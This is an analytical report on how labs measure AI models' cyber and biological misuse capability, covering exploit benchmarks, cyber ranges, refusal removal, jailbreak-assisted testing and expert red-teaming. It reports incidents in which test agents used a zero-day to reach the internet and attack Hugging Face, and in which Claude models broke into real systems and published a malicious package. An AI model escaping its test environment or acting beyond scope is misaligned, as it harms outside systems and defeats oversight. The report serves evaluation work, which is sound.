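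The check can also miss real problems. CAISI's result on GPQA-Diamond was 91.4%, plus or minus 2.0 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of a point or two from rounding the weights. Both benchmarks also consist of single questions with short answers. A fault in how the software passes commands between the model and its tools would barely affect these scores, but it could ruin a cyber test in which the model runs hundreds of commands. Reproducing a published cyber score as well would address this, but Z.ai had reported none for GLM-5.2. It did publish some for GLM-5.3, so later testers have a more relevant check.

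Agreement between independent testers can partly fill the gap. Irregular tested its own copy of GLM-5.2's weights and, like CAISI, found the model's cyber ability to be in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6's. Two separate set-ups are unlikely to contain the same serious mistake, although both could have failed to draw out the model's full ability.

### Tools, time and number of attempts

For tasks that need many steps, the tester also has to supply a harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes on its commands and ends the run. CAISI used the standard agent in Inspect, an open-source testing program from UK AISI. With this agent, the model repeatedly reasons, runs a command and reads the result. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted the harness to closely match the benchmark's official one and let each model send up to 300 messages per task.

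On two other benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of software engineering, CAISI limited each model to a million weighted tokens per task. Tokens the model writes count in full. New tokens it reads count at 23%, and all tokens sent to it, including those the harness sends again at each step, count at 2%. For example, a model that writes 200,000 tokens, reads a million new ones and receives 20 million in total has used 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens.

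An attacker could easily afford more tokens than CAISI allows. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's $20.40 exploit trial with GLM-5.3-Flash used at least 100 million tokens. Even if all of them were repeated input, they would count as at least two million weighted tokens, twice CAISI's limit. The limit is sensible for comparing dozens of models at a reasonable cost, but a criminal group might spend more on a single valuable target. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, another software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, harness and token limits.

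Repeated attempts help an attacker too, although less than they would if each try were independent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, models this effect. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again. To allow for this, the study replaces k with k^α, where an α below 1 means that each extra try adds less than an independent one would.

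If p is 5%, 12 independent tries give a 46% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, those 12 tries are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and the chance falls to 16%. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They judged this feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching published code for flaws, but likely to deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. The attacker must also be able to tell which try worked, which is usually obvious with an exploit but may take weeks with a laboratory procedure.

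Because of these choices, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can do so, unless it cheated or had seen the answer in training. A model that fails has shown only that it didn't succeed with those tools, that prompt and that budget. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its true ability, which may be much higher. OpenAI says the same about its own hacking tests. If testers try several serious methods and none improves the score, the true ability is probably not far above it. But a lab can use a low score to conclude that a model is safe only if it has good reason to think that attackers won't find a better method.

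### Refusals and equal treatment

A refusal usually counts as a failure in a capability test, even if the model can do the task. CAISI therefore tested the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards because CAISI hosted it itself. CAISI did not remove any model's trained refusals or test versions from which others had removed them.

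This treated every model the same way, but the effects may have differed. GLM-5.2 never refused to develop an exploit when CAISI tested its safeguards on ten ExploitBench tasks, so its trained refusals probably lowered its scores on the cyber capability tests little or not at all. If an American model still refused some tasks with its filters off, its score would understate its ability and make GLM-5.2 look closer to it than it really was.

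The right treatment depends on what the comparison is for:

- To find out how far Chinese developers trail American ones, the tester should remove refusals from all the models, by whatever means work for each.
- To find out what a criminal could do next week, the tester should compare GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed against Claude as Anthropic sells it, with all its safeguards on.

CAISI's capability tests show more of the American models' ability than a customer could use, and possibly less of GLM-5.2's than a determined attacker could draw out. Any gap for GLM-5.2 is probably small for exploits, since the model was already willing to help with them. It could be larger for biology, where the model refused some of CAISI's sensitive questions.

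A private tester also needs a company's cooperation to get a closed model without its filters. SaferAI found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it couldn't finish the cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. These results are useful evidence about safeguards, but they leave the comparison of ability incomplete. Anthropic can switch off the safeguards on Claude, but not on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lab's own models may therefore be the only closed models in its published comparison that were tested without safeguards.

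### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Besides removing refusals, an attacker with the weights can train the model further on the harmful task. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

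OpenAI first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general ability. OpenAI then trained one version to do better at biology, with practice in using a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. It did not release either version.

The biology version scored close to o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High level. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The one-point lead means very little, since the margins of error on some of the tests are several points. In the model card's results, which are for a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on that test too. On a new set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, every model scored below 36.4%, the score OpenAI used to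 represent a strong human expert. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3–5 points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528.

The extra cyber training achieved much less. The retrained model finished three points behind o3 on the professional-level puzzles, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, and none added more than four points.

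OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain, even after this training. It also concluded that the model did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. For that second claim it compared gpt-oss with three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. But the models did not all get the same help in the biology tests:

| | Retrained gpt-oss | o3 | The three Chinese models |
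|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trained away | Trained away | Avoided with jailbreak prompts |
| Extra training to maximise biological risk | Yes | No | No |
| Web browsing | Yes | Yes | No, except for DeepSeek's in some tests |

Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to retrain every model in the comparison, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst the Chinese models could do.

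The unequal treatment biases the comparison against OpenAI's own conclusion. Suppose the retrained gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and a Chinese model scores 57 without retraining. The measured gap is three points, but if the same retraining would have raised the Chinese model to 62, gpt-oss adds nothing. The measured gap therefore tends to overstate what gpt-oss adds, and OpenAI could reasonably say the true addition was no larger than that. The main weakness is that a real attacker might have retrained gpt-oss better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple.

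But anyone who uses the same numbers to judge the Chinese models will underestimate them. A lab can easily underestimate a foreign model in its own tests too, since it has spent years learning to get the best out of its own models and perhaps a week on the rival's. This makes a reassuring result less convincing and an alarming one more so, because the model did well despite the disadvantage. The bias reverses if the lab works hard on the foreign model and runs its own on default settings.

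OpenAI's cyber comparison measured gpt-oss against only one other model, o3, and included no Chinese models. The results could therefore support a claim about the level gpt-oss had reached, but they couldn't show whether it was better at hacking than other open-weight models.

Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's methods. The evaluation nonprofit METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang read a draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, describes its review as intentionally narrow (METR, 2025). OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. Retraining three Chinese models would have been hard within those limits.

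The study's findings are now mostly of historical interest. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, although that network was not one of OpenAI's five. Extra cyber training failed in 2025, but it may work better on these models. General weaknesses in long tasks held gpt-oss back, and a model that has largely overcome them might gain more from specialised practice. The method is still useful, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered only the model as released and did not test what such training could do.

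### Isolating the test

A capable model with hacking tools and no filters can do real damage during a test. OpenAI's agents used a zero-day to reach the internet from their test, then attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it now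 sets requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A tester who has a foreign model's weights can run the whole experiment on machines with no internet connection. A hosted model needs a connection to its developer's servers, so the tester has to allow that connection and block all others from the machines where the model runs commands.

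## Measuring cyber capability

Once the model runs properly on isolated machines, the lab chooses its cyber tests. Hacking takes several skills that don't always go together. Someone who breaks into a company's network has to find a flaw in its software, turn the flaw into an exploit, deliver the exploit, move from one computer to the next and avoid detection. Most tests cover one or two of these steps and provide the rest. Common tests range from reproducing known flaws, solving puzzles and building exploits to attacking simulated networks and supervised trials on real software. More realistic tests cost more and are harder to repeat, so there are usually many results from the less realistic tests and only a few from the most realistic.

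### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym contains 1,507 old flaws from 188 software projects. In its main setting, the model gets a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) points out that the main condition for success is a crash.

A pass shows that the model can read a large amount of unfamiliar code and work out how to reach a particular fault. It doesn't show that the model would have noticed the fault without the description, or that it could turn a crash, which might only lose a user some unsaved work, into an exploit that gives an attacker control. When Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, Axios described CyberGym as a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities. That slightly overstates the task, because the model starts with a description of what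 to look for. noze makes the same objection to both CyberGym and its successor, ExploitGym. A high CyberGym score is a good reason to run harder tests, but it is weak evidence of danger by itself.

### Puzzle challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. CAISI's CTF-Archive benchmark consists of 285 difficult challenges from a training platform that Arizona State University developed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 48.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points.

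These puzzles test real techniques, but each is designed to have a solution, so the model can start from the assumption that there is a way in. It also usually has only a small amount of code to search. An attacker examining a well-maintained program can't be sure there is a way in and may spend weeks finding nothing.

The ranking of models can also change on harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and CAISI's puzzle results fit that claim. But when CAISI ran both models on ExploitBench, Mythos scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, a gap about ten times its standard error. A lab that tested a foreign model only on puzzles could therefore badly misjudge how well it builds exploits.

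UK AISI has made its tests progressively harder in response to rising scores. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks, which those challenges don't cover.

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench because a test that counts a crash as success can't distinguish a model that crashes a browser from one that takes it over. The benchmark covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and divides exploiting each one into 16 stages, which Lee and Brumley call capability flags. For each flaw, the model gets V8's source code, copies of the engine with and without the flaw, a short description, ordinary programming tools and the patch that fixed the flaw. It doesn't get an input that triggers the flaw.

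The flags form five tiers. V8's sandbox is an important boundary that confines the effects of a flaw to one region of memory. The last three columns below show the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one flag in the tier during three attempts. Lee and Brumley published these results in May 2026.

| Tier | Flags | What the model has shown it can do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
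|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Make the engine run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Triggering | 3 | Make the faulty engine misbehave where the fixed one doesn't | 37 | 27 | 13 |
| Primitives inside the sandbox | 4 | Read or change memory within the barrier | 35 | 13 | 3 |
| Primitives outside the sandbox | 5 | Read or change memory beyond the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Control | 2 | Redirect the engine or, at the very top, run code of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 1 | 0 |

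A primitive is a reusable building block of an exploit, such as the ability to read any location in memory. Earning the coverage flags mostly requires reading the patch, and nearly every model did so. Far fewer escaped the sandbox. Mythos reached the top flag, arbitrary code execution, on all 18 flaws in the last row. GPT-5.5's one success in that row was only a redirection. Z.ai's entry at the time, GLM-5.1, never escaped the sandbox, so the complete exploits GLM-5.3 built a few months later were a large step for the company.

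A program awards the flags, and no person or model judges the result. It tests each exploit in three rounds with new random secrets each time. The exploit must pass all three to earn a flag, so one that works only occasionally gets no credit. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one step of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of money or hours because companies' prices and server speeds vary for reasons unrelated to their models' skill.

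The model can submit any number of programs during an attempt. As *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes, any flag that one program earns counts for the whole attempt. A model might earn a flag for reading memory with one program and a flag for writing to it with another, without ever combining the two. But it can earn the flag for arbitrary code execution only with a program that works from start to finish.

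### Why a third of the flags may contain no exploit

CAISI scores ExploitBench by the percentage of available flags a model captures, so models with very different abilities can get similar scores. Suppose all 16 flags apply to every flaw. A model that triggered all 41 flaws but never built a primitive would capture five flags each time and score 31%. A model that built complete exploits for 13 flaws and captured no flags on the other 28 would score 32%. The second model's output would be far more useful to an attacker, who could do little with the first's.

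In their joint tests of Kimi K3, for example, UK AISI and CAISI gave the model a score of 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average score as 76.2%. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that Kimi K3 had about two-fifths of the leaders' ability, but it had shown no ability to produce the finished exploit needed by a criminal group that can't write its own.

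Partial progress still has some value, because a skilled exploit writer could turn a model's primitives into a complete exploit, perhaps saving days of work. A careful tester would therefore publish both the score and the number of complete exploits, since the score may be the better measure of the risk from expert attackers and the number of complete exploits may be better for other attackers.

UK AISI and CAISI were right to describe Kimi K3's performance as significantly below that of the leading models, but its score of zero doesn't prove that it can't build a complete exploit. If its true success rate were 7% on each task, it would still fail all 41 about one time in 20.

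Even arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench falls short of a full attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) compares it to taking control of one browser tab. An attacker would normally need to get past further protections to reach the rest of the computer. The flaws are also known and the model has the patch, so the test resembles an attack on people who haven't updated their browsers. The tasks are still difficult. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in the deployed version of V8.

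### ExploitGym

ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. It also gives the model more help, providing an input that triggers the flaw along with the source code and a description. The model has to run code on a target machine whose security should block it, then use that access to retrieve a secret.

Cheng and colleagues explain that the standard version has a two-hour limit and leaves certain security protections off, so a pass shows that the model can turn a known flaw into control of a partly unprotected program. ExploitBench requires more, because Lee and Brumley leave V8's sandbox on, but it covers far fewer kinds of software.

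Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it got in through a flaw other than the intended one. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to identify these cases and doesn't count them, which leaves 157 successes, about 17% of all tasks. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well a model exploits a given flaw. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the higher figure is also relevant to a misuse test. The gap was proportionally larger for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 15 tasks by the rules and 36 in total.

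The time limit also affects the results. Lee and Brumley note that some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. A slow server can make a capable model look weak, and a real attacker may have more than two hours. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

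Anthropic's main benchmark comparison counts complete exploits on ExploitBench, not flags. GLM-5.3's 50 exploits in 410 attempts are a rate of 12.2% and Mythos Preview's 56 are 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of this difference would be:

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from −3 to +6 points. The results are compatible with anything from GLM-5.3 being three points better than Mythos to Mythos being six points better.

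That interval is probably too narrow. The 410 attempts are presumably ten at each of only 41 flaws, and a model that can exploit a flaw once can often do it again. Fifty successes could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited five flaws every time or 25 flaws twice each. In the first case, the result depends heavily on which flaws the benchmark includes.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each flaw and ρ is the correlation between them. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 410 attempts give about as much information as 75 independent ones. The interval then widens to about −9 to +12 points. However, both models attempted the same flaws, and if they succeeded on the same ones, some of the uncertainty cancels out and the interval narrows. Calculating it properly would require both models' results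 for each flaw.

So the test shows no clear difference between the two models, but that doesn't make them equal. If Anthropic had made ten attempts with each model and each had succeeded once, the measured difference would have been zero, but so few attempts would have shown almost nothing. To support a claim of equality, a tester should decide in advance how large a gap would matter and then show that the whole interval falls within it. If Anthropic had chosen five points, the simple interval would narrowly miss that standard because it reaches six, and the wider interval would miss it by much more.

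Fasano and colleagues write in their summary that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong capabilities for building complete exploits autonomously. They don't claim that the two models are equal. The benchmark supports their claim much better than it supports a ranking of the two models. GLM-5.3's success rate has a simple 95% interval of 9% to 15%, which is far from zero, and an attacker can try more than once. If the lab's threshold is an absolute level of ability, the comparison with Mythos Preview hardly matters.

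Mythos's 13.7% is surprisingly low, though. In Lee and Brumley's earlier tests, it built complete exploits for 18 of the 41 flaws, with a median of two successes in three attempts across those 18. This implies at least 28 successes in 123 attempts, or 23%. The later tests may have used a different harness, a smaller budget or a stricter definition of a complete exploit. A set-up that stops Mythos from exploiting flaws it can usually exploit could hide a real gap between the models. But it might also have held GLM-5.3 back, in which case 12.2% understates what an attacker could get from it.

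The results from Anthropic's internal binary-exploitation benchmark are even less certain. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four of 100 randomly selected tasks and Mythos on six. GLM-5.3's true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and Mythos's from about 2% to 13%. A simple interval for Mythos's lead, which is rough with so few successes, runs from about −4 to +8 percentage points. Mythos could be several times as good at these tasks, or slightly worse. Anthropic would need to test each model on roughly 1,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 4% and 6%.

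The same arithmetic applies to the comparison with Kimi K3, which Tom's Hardware lists at zero. If the two models were equally able and had four successes between them, GLM-5.3 would get all four about 6% of the time, so this comparison alone is suggestive but not conclusive. Including other open-weight models strengthens the case. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero, and according to Kumari, so did GLM-5.2. If all four models were equally able, GLM-5.3 would get all four successes only about 0.4% of the time. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that GLM-5.3 is ahead of other open-weight models than that it has caught up with Mythos.

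### Attacks on a simulated network

Exploit benchmarks end when the model controls one program, while a cyber range tests what it can do next. The Last Ones, the range used in the joint Kimi K3 tests, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers and servers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

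Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI found that, on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the chain in one of its ten attempts. If its average covers the same ten, the other nine averaged about step 15. Four publicly released closed models had already finished the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

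The average is useful for comparing models, but reaching step 17 of 32 doesn't mean doing half the damage. Steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker who gets stuck halfway may have stolen valuable records or nothing. The single completed run is more striking because it shows that the model can carry out the entire attack without help. The model's success rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

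UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They are careful about anything better defended, for good reasons:

- **Nobody defends the network.** UK AISI says that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools. In a real company, a security team might notice the intruder at step 5 and disconnect the machine.
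- **Noise costs nothing.** The model loses no points for actions that would set off alerts. It can try hundreds of passwords or scan every computer, which could end a real attack quickly.
- **There is an intended route.** The designers built a path through the network, so persistence will eventually pay off. A real network may have no path from where the attacker starts.

These limits and the free starting access make the range easier to attack than a real network. The Last Ones may still resemble a small clinic with old software and no security staff quite closely, though not a large bank. The tests also leave out some advantages of real attackers, who can use more than 100 million tokens or tell the model what to try next when it gets stuck. The range is probably a fair test of cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations, but not of attacks on well-defended infrastructure.

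### Expert trials on real software

In the tests closest to a real attack, a researcher gives a model current software, asks it to find and exploit flaws, and occasionally checks its work. The model succeeds if it produces a working exploit that the researcher can run. Anthropic ran such tests on GLM-5.3 in isolated environments.

A researcher spent less than an hour on the day-long browser trial, and Kumari reports that the exploit could read any file on a user's computer when the user visited a malicious page. The model found the flaws itself. The trial therefore went well beyond ExploitBench, which gives the model a known flaw and its patch and ends with control of the engine. Anthropic's researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network-connected devices.

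In the $20.40 trial with GLM-5.3-Flash, by contrast, the model was given two known flaws to start from, one of them in Chrome. It ran for eight hours and needed 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. If the researcher's time was worth $150 an hour, those 20 minutes cost $50, more than twice as much as the model.

In such trials, the model can't have memorised the exploit, because nobody knew about the flaw, whereas the flaws in ExploitBench and their fixes are public. Unlike benchmarks, trials also measure the human time and money an attack takes, which largely determine who could carry it out and how often. The browser result is therefore stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 can do real harm than the 50 successes on ExploitBench, even though it is a single case.

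But a single case can't establish a success rate, and Kumari's account lists what the model achieved but not how many sessions produced nothing. If Flash succeeded on its only attempt, $20.40 is a reasonable estimate of what an exploit costs. If nine similar attempts had failed first, a success would cost about $204, which is still cheap, and the human time would rise from 20 minutes to more than three hours.

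The trials also had no control group. Anthropic's researchers are experts, and an expert can help a lot in under an hour, for example by choosing a promising component or recognising a dead end. To measure uplift, Anthropic would have to compare them with equally skilled researchers who used only older tools. To learn how much the model helps ordinary criminals, it would have to repeat the trials with people who can't write exploits. Without those comparisons, the trials show what GLM-5.3 can do with a little of an expert's time, but not how much the results depended on the expert's judgement.

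Labs can report how often a model fails at cyber tasks as well as its best result, and Anthropic has done so for two models. When it described an exploit that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for Firefox, it disclosed that the model had succeeded in only two cases, despite hundreds of attempts at dozens of flaws, and that the test environment lacked some of a modern browser's security features. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits for eight of 18 recent Firefox patches.

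The research organisation Epoch AI did the same in a trial of GLM-5.3, described in the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Epoch AI gave the model a browser version and the public code changes made after its release. Some of those changes fixed security flaws still present in the version people were using. The model worked autonomously and succeeded if its exploit could read a file on the computer of someone who visited a web page. It did this for all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, in 12 to 48 hours and for about $1,000. It failed on Chrome, after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000.

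In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox for $1,000 but failed on Chrome, so the Firefox result alone could have misled readers about other browsers. A stronger model might still succeed on Chrome. The failure doesn't contradict Anthropic's $20.40 Chrome exploit, because Flash started with two identified flaws, while Epoch AI's task also required working out which changes were worth exploiting.

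In all six attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded by rediscovering the same unpublished flaw and using it to escape the browser's isolated process, so the results amount to fewer than six separate demonstrations. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The trial shows that GLM-5.3 could repeatedly attack Firefox while the flaw was open. New trials would be needed to measure its success rate against later versions, which could be much lower.

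Even a trial that counts every failure tests a model only as far as building an exploit. In its Firefox work, Anthropic notes that a real campaign also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and resources. It argues that scarce expertise has historically limited exploit-building more than any other step. If so, a model that removes this obstacle could matter a great deal even if it helps with nothing else, but the other steps would still limit how many organisations an attacker could reach.

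## Measuring biological, chemical and nuclear uplift

Testers can find out in minutes whether a software exploit works by running it on an isolated machine, but they can't safely test a model's advice on making a biological weapon this way, because following the advice would mean making the weapon. They therefore assess the model indirectly, by giving it exams, having specialists mark its plans, letting experts question it for hours, or observing whether it helps beginners with harmless laboratory work.

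Laboratory work also gives much slower feedback than hacking. Someone growing cells may wait a week to find out that the cells have died, and may never learn why. So a model's advice has to be nearly right from the start, and a person has to carry it out by hand. Tests run entirely on a computer measure the advice but not the person's ability to use it.

### Expert question sets

The best-known biology exam is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested gpt-oss for OpenAI. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical virology lab work and focus on troubleshooting failed experiments. They include methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material. When the test came out in April 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A year later, SecureBio measured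 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than the score of any expert who had taken the test.

The experts' scores look low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question lists several statements, and a candidate gets credit only for choosing all the correct ones and no others. If every question had six statements and candidates judged each one independently, a candidate who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 23% of questions right (0.78⁶), and one who judged 87% correctly would get about 43% right (0.87⁶). So o3 did clearly better than the virologists, but its lead on individual statements may have been much smaller than its lead in the scores.

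Scores for Chinese models are available on a sister exam, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions about routine laboratory methods. The American company Reflection AI gave it to 13 open-weight models, including several from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, before releasing its own model, Beam. The results appear in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 is included here for comparison:

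| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Reflection AI | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | Reflection AI | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio | 56.2% |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Reflection AI | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reflection AI | 47.7% |

All five models scored well above 33%, which is itself higher than the median for expert biologists who answered questions matched to their expertise. Kimi K3's lead over GPT-5.5 means little, because different testers ran the two models and, with 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. But the results suggest that a model anyone can download answers such questions about as well as a leading closed model did a few months earlier.

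Reflection AI also had a stake in these numbers. It judged Beam by marginal risk, so high scores for Chinese models supported its case for releasing Beam, while alarming findings about GLM-5.3 supported Anthropic's case for restricting such models. These interests could bias either company's results, but they don't show that the figures are wrong.

Models refuse some exam questions, and evaluators score those refusals differently. Reflection AI counted them as wrong answers on this test, while SecureBio sometimes reports accuracy on only the questions a model answered. By SecureBio's measure, Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on an exam about especially worrying human pathogens, but Claude had refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may well have been easier or less sensitive.

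Even when a model doesn't refuse questions, its exam score doesn't show that it can help someone do the work. Specialists write the exam questions in technical language and include the facts needed to answer them. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognise a bad one. Reflection AI says that its molecular biology scores don't show whether a model can complete a laboratory procedure or improve a user's results.

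### Long-form plans

In a long-form task, the model might have to plan a project, explain which methods it would use and anticipate what could go wrong. Specialists then mark the plan against a list of points that a good answer must contain and errors it must avoid. This can show whether the model puts the steps in a sensible order and notices missing information, both of which are easy to overlook with a multiple-choice exam.

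SecureBio's World-Class Biology test uses this style of marking for 96 difficult questions, each narrower in scope than a request for a complete plan. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. In a separate test, SecureBio had models plan a protein-design project that could have harmful uses, then carry out parts of it with specialist software. GPT-5.5 showed a strong understanding of the biology, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability.

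Specialists are expensive, so testers often use models to grade answers instead. SecureBio used one to grade the protein-design plans. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI used a jury of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, all of which it was also evaluating on that test. A model grader might reward an answer for resembling what it would have written itself, even when both contain the same mistakes.

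Human specialists can judge whether a plan looks right but usually can't try it. Scoring each step separately can also overstate how useful a plan is. A plan with 19 of its 20 steps right might score 95%, but if the wrong step stops the project, a beginner gets no result. An expert might notice the mistake and correct it, so the same plan could help an expert much more than a beginner.

### Expert red-teaming

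In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely, follow up on its answers and try to find the limits of what it knows and will say. Three biologists at SecureBio, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours doing this with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They tested the models without OpenAI's usual biological content filter, but the models still had their refusal training.

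The biologists found that the models discussed concepts but usually withheld practical details. They thought this probably limited how much the models could help beginners, but that experienced people might still use them to choose research directions or identify the main obstacles. The models sometimes refused less firmly when given a harmless-sounding explanation for a request. In one conversation about ordinary research, a model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a published paper and repeated the mistake until a biologist pointed it out.

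A conversation like this can uncover abilities that the designers of a fixed test didn't think to include. But experts can be poor substitutes for beginners, who might have believed the misreading that the biologist caught. The 22 hours of conversation also don't produce a success rate. A different team might ask different questions and reach a different judgement, especially about a model that refuses to discuss their specialism. Because of such refusals, two of SecureBio's three experts couldn't establish the full extent of the models' knowledge in their own fields.

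A lab testing an open-weight Chinese model has an advantage because it can remove the model's refusals and continue the conversation. It still needs experts who know enough to judge the answers, and those experts will mostly learn how the model could help other experts.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

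Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no laboratory instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

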